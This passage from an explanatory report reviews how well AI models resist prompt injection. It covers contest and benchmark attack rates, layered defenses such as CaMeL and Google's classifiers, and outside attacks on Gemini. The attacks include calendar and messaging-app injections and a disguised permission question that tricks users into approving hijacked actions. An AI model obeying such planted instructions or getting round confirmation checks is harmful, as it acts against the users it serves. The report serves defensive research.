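Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training matter more for robustness than raw capability. Training against injections doesn't guarantee robustness, though. MetaSecAlign, which was also tested, had that training but belonged to a group of open models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

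The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models harder to hijack. In the 2025 contest, letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering made it only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. In 2026, the organizers replayed a set of successful attacks against Kimi K2, which worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of only three models that reasoned during the 2026 contest, but it had the highest attack success rate.

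The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because participants had developed some of the attacks against it and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But the collection contained at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked again, the rate for the rest would be about 36%, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was clearly more resistant to these attacks, but the test can't show whether the cause was capability or training.

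### Did capability or training make newer Claude models more robust?

Anthropic publishes more figures on prompt injection than its competitors, and its newer Claude models generally do better. VentureBeat reported browser test results from a May 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. When the models had no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview.

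The improvement continued over the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark built on attacks from the public contests. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time against Fable 5, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of Google's smaller, faster models, so size was evidently not the deciding factor.

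Capability alone does not explain the trend, because several more capable Claude models were no harder to hijack than less capable ones. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured the same attack success rate, 13.8%, for Sonnet 4 and its successor Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 12.0% for the smaller Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding tests, according to VentureBeat. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best Gray Swan result to date, but that its scores on coding and computer-use tests were between those of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

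VentureBeat reports that in OpenAI's figures, too, the score for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

Targeted training is the more likely explanation for most of the improvement, given these exceptions and the large differences between companies with similarly capable models. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities for agents, so its newer models have probably had more of this training. But they are also more capable, and capability may make the training more effective. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the attack data, an experiment that is also missing for Gemini.

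The Claude figures also don't form a single series, because the tests keep changing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September the model's rate was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Anthropic also changed its browser test between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose rates were 13.8% and 50.7%.

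The number of attempts and the type of task can matter more than the choice of model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

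Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from a test that used a fixed set of attacks developed against other models, so the test is more like Google DeepMind's static test than its adaptive ones. Gemini 2.5 also looked much safer in the static test than it was. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a more capable model, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

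## Why are several layers of defense needed, and have they held in Google's products?

Training made Gemini 2.5 harder to hijack, but Shi and colleagues don't regard it as a complete defense. A developer can train a model only on known attacks, and an attacker can phrase an injection in endless ways, so nobody can list every possible trigger in advance. Gemini 2.5's resistance to attack methods outside its training is also unknown.

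Google DeepMind concludes that training is necessary but not enough, and recommends defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get through. But a trigger that reads like a routine office note may get past a filter and also persuade the model, in which case the second layer adds much less protection.

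### The one experiment that combined two layers

Shi and colleagues tested one combination, adding the Warning defense to the trained model's prompt. They ran new TAP searches in the calendar scenario. The table shows the best trigger's attack success rate (ASR), in percent, alongside the earlier results.

| Model | Without the Warning | With the Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100.0 | 10.8 |
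| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 6.2 |

Combining the trained Gemini 2.5 with the Warning worked best, but most of the protection came from the Warning, which lowered Gemini 2.5's attack success rate by 88.4 percentage points. With the Warning in place, moving from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate by only 4.6 points, from 54 successful attacks in 500 conversations to 31.

If the two protections had worked independently, about 10.2% of attacks would have succeeded (94.6% of 10.8%). The measured 6.2% is lower, perhaps because the Warning works better on the trained model. The difference could also be luck, since each figure comes from a single random search.

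The experiment is a weak test of defense in depth for two other reasons. The Warning may be overfitted to this simple kind of data theft, and both protections depend on the same model following the defender's instructions over the attacker's. A filter or permission rule outside the model would be a more independent second layer.

Results from other companies suggest that such layers can greatly reduce successful attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in a browser and from 7.03% to 2.09% in a coding environment. Meta reported that a classifier and a second model that audits the agent's behavior together reduced the rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo. Meta's figures come from a public benchmark, while Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model. Anthropic's browser safeguards are part of its own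 products, so a company that builds an agent on the model alone doesn't get the 0.5% rate.

### CaMeL limits what a hijacked model can do

The report also recommends system-level defenses, which are protections built around the model, and cites CaMeL as an example. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Because injections will sometimes fool a model, CaMeL is designed to restrict what can happen when they do.

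It divides the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. The first model receives the user's request but none of the retrieved material, and writes a short program to carry it out. The second model processes the retrieved material but can't call tools. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the program fetches the email, passes it to the second model and displays the result. A trigger in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't make the system send a passport number to the attacker, because the program contains no step for sending anything.

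Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a file to a colleague whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the assistant, still following its plan, will send the file to the wrong person.

CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might allow the assistant to send a file only to people who already have access to it, or to an address the user typed. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user for approval.

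On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The security guarantee comes from the interpreter's rules, so it doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack.

Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover. The planning model has to write its program without seeing the tools' results, so it can get their format wrong. It also can't plan a task whose steps are in the retrieved material, which is a problem for the User Instruction Classifier too.

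The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write for each tool. If they are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they may start agreeing without reading. And CaMeL isn't designed to stop attacks that only change what the assistant tells the user, such as a false summary, because they break no rule about tools.

### The layers Google says it uses

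Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published a few weeks after the Gemini report, lists five protections that supplement the trained model in the Gemini app and in Workspace, the company's office software suite.

Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions and remove the affected material before Gemini answers. Google was still rolling these out in June 2025. Google also places reminders around the retrieved content, telling Gemini to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. The classifiers resemble the retrieved-data classifier that Google DeepMind tested, and the reminders resemble its Warning defense. Of these two, only the Warning defense held up in the tests.

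Two other layers don't require a model to recognize an attack. In the first, Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, because loading an image can send private data to an attacker's server. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious. In the second, Gemini may ask the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. The fifth layer notifies users when Google has stopped an attack, which may help them recognize the next one.

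The post gives no success rate for attacks against any of these layers or the whole system. Its claim that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware is not about indirect prompt injections.

Chrome's AI agent, which can browse and act on websites for the user, has a layer much closer to the User Instruction Classifier. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025), by Parker of Google's Chrome security team, describes a separate model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can block it. This model receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Parker says the design draws partly on CaMeL.

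By 2026, Google presented defense as a continuous process. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Google collects new attacks from its own staff, automated searches, public disclosures and outside researchers, whom it pays for reporting vulnerabilities. It reproduces each attack, generates variations with a tool called Simula, and uses these variations to retrain its classifiers, revise its prompts and harden Gemini itself.

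Retraining takes time, so Google also keeps a set of rules that it can change quickly. They set which tools Gemini may call and in what order, and which links it may show. A new rule can block a known attack before the models have learned to resist it.

Google tests its classifiers on synthetic examples held back from training. This shows whether a classifier recognizes new variations of a known attack, but not how it would handle a new kind of attack. The same limitation affected Gemini 2.5, although a steady supply of attacks from outsiders makes it less serious for the classifiers.

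Google also simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defense switched on and then off. Gavish says that model hardening has reduced successful attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures. The 75% improvement he mentions is in generating synthetic data.

### How outsiders got past the layers

Outside researchers have twice shown that they could hijack Gemini in Google's own products. Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted text in emails and calendar invitations. When the user asked about their messages or schedule, the text could make the assistant operate household appliances, stream video of the user over Zoom or reveal the user's location. They presented the work at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2025. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) describes a later attack as a direct sequel to this work.

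Google already had a rule that stopped injections from immediately activating an unrelated tool, so a calendar entry couldn't directly make Gemini open a window. Nassi and colleagues got around this rule with an existing technique that delays the action until the user's next message. Google then blocked delayed actions and stopped injected text from chaining tools, and the researchers lowered their risk assessment to "Very Low-Medium".

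Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, soon found a way around the new protections. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how a message from an app such as WhatsApp or Slack could hijack Gemini's voice assistant on Android when the assistant read out the user's notifications. SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025 and published it in June 2026.

The protections added after the calendar research stopped the old technique, which failed every time Yair tried it. But Gemini would still act if it had asked the user for permission and the user had said yes. Yair therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a form that the user wouldn't notice or understand, together with a harmless question that the user would answer. He inferred from the outside that Google's check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last output. The check matched the user's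 "yes" to the permission request, although the user had meant to answer the harmless question.

The layers here were not independent. User confirmation is supposed to protect the user after an injection has taken control of the model, but the hijacked model wrote the confirmation question. The two-step attack that Shi and colleagues described against the User Instruction Classifier would exploit a similar weakness. A confirmation step would be more independent if ordinary software generated the question from the pending action, in a fixed form that the model couldn't change.

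The link check failed because it relied on a web domain's reputation, and a reputable domain can later redirect visitors elsewhere. In Yair's demonstration, Gemini followed such a redirect and the phone joined a Zoom call.

Yair could also use the false confirmation to store an invented fact in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a recurring task, neither of which the calendar attack had achieved. Because the memory belongs to the user's account, the false information could affect Gemini on the user's other devices.

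Some of the harm required no tools. Gemini could announce a fake message and attribute it to a real contact, and a user who was driving would have little reason to doubt it. Neither a confirmation step nor a system like CaMeL would prevent this, because the assistant is only reading something aloud. Protection has to come from the model or from a filter that removes the attacker's text.

Google chose to improve its filter, a content classifier. On 14 November 2025, about three months after SafeBreach's report, it confirmed that the improvements had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real users. But adaptive attacks usually got past the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, so an attacker may still be able to evade the improved classifier by rewriting Yair's messages. SafeBreach doesn't mention any change to the confirmation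 check.

Neither project produced a success rate comparable with Google DeepMind's, and the attacks worked only if the victim asked for notifications and then answered a question. Still, the attacks show that several layers can fail together when an attacker designs one attack to get past all of them. Real attackers seem less inventive so far. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, a Google scan of the public web found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but little sophistication.

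### What outsiders can check about newer Gemini models

Google published detailed results for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 but disclosed much less about Gemini 3. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four AI companies in mid-2026 and found that Google claimed increased resistance to prompt injection but published no success rate. Google's separate report on severe risks included attacks by testers but did not cover prompt injection.

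Google made a similar claim when it announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that Google considers Argon more resistant to indirect prompt injection than any model it had previously shipped, but gives no figure. Google has also added monitors that check the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. These could catch an injection that the model and the filters missed. How independent the monitors are depends partly on whether injected text can also influence the reasoning they check.

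The adversarial robustness chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks that could help users carry out cyberattacks or cause chemical or biological harm. The user is the attacker in these cases, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a malicious email could make Gemini act against its user.

In the swarm experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attackers eventually hijacked Argon in about a third of the scenarios. But the experiments tested the model without external defenses, so the result can't show how much Google's monitors and other layers would reduce the risk.

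Less is known about Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google made available to selected users in October. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Carbon. The benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and counts outcomes such as stolen data or ransomware. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if even one of its attacks worked, Carbon isn't immune.
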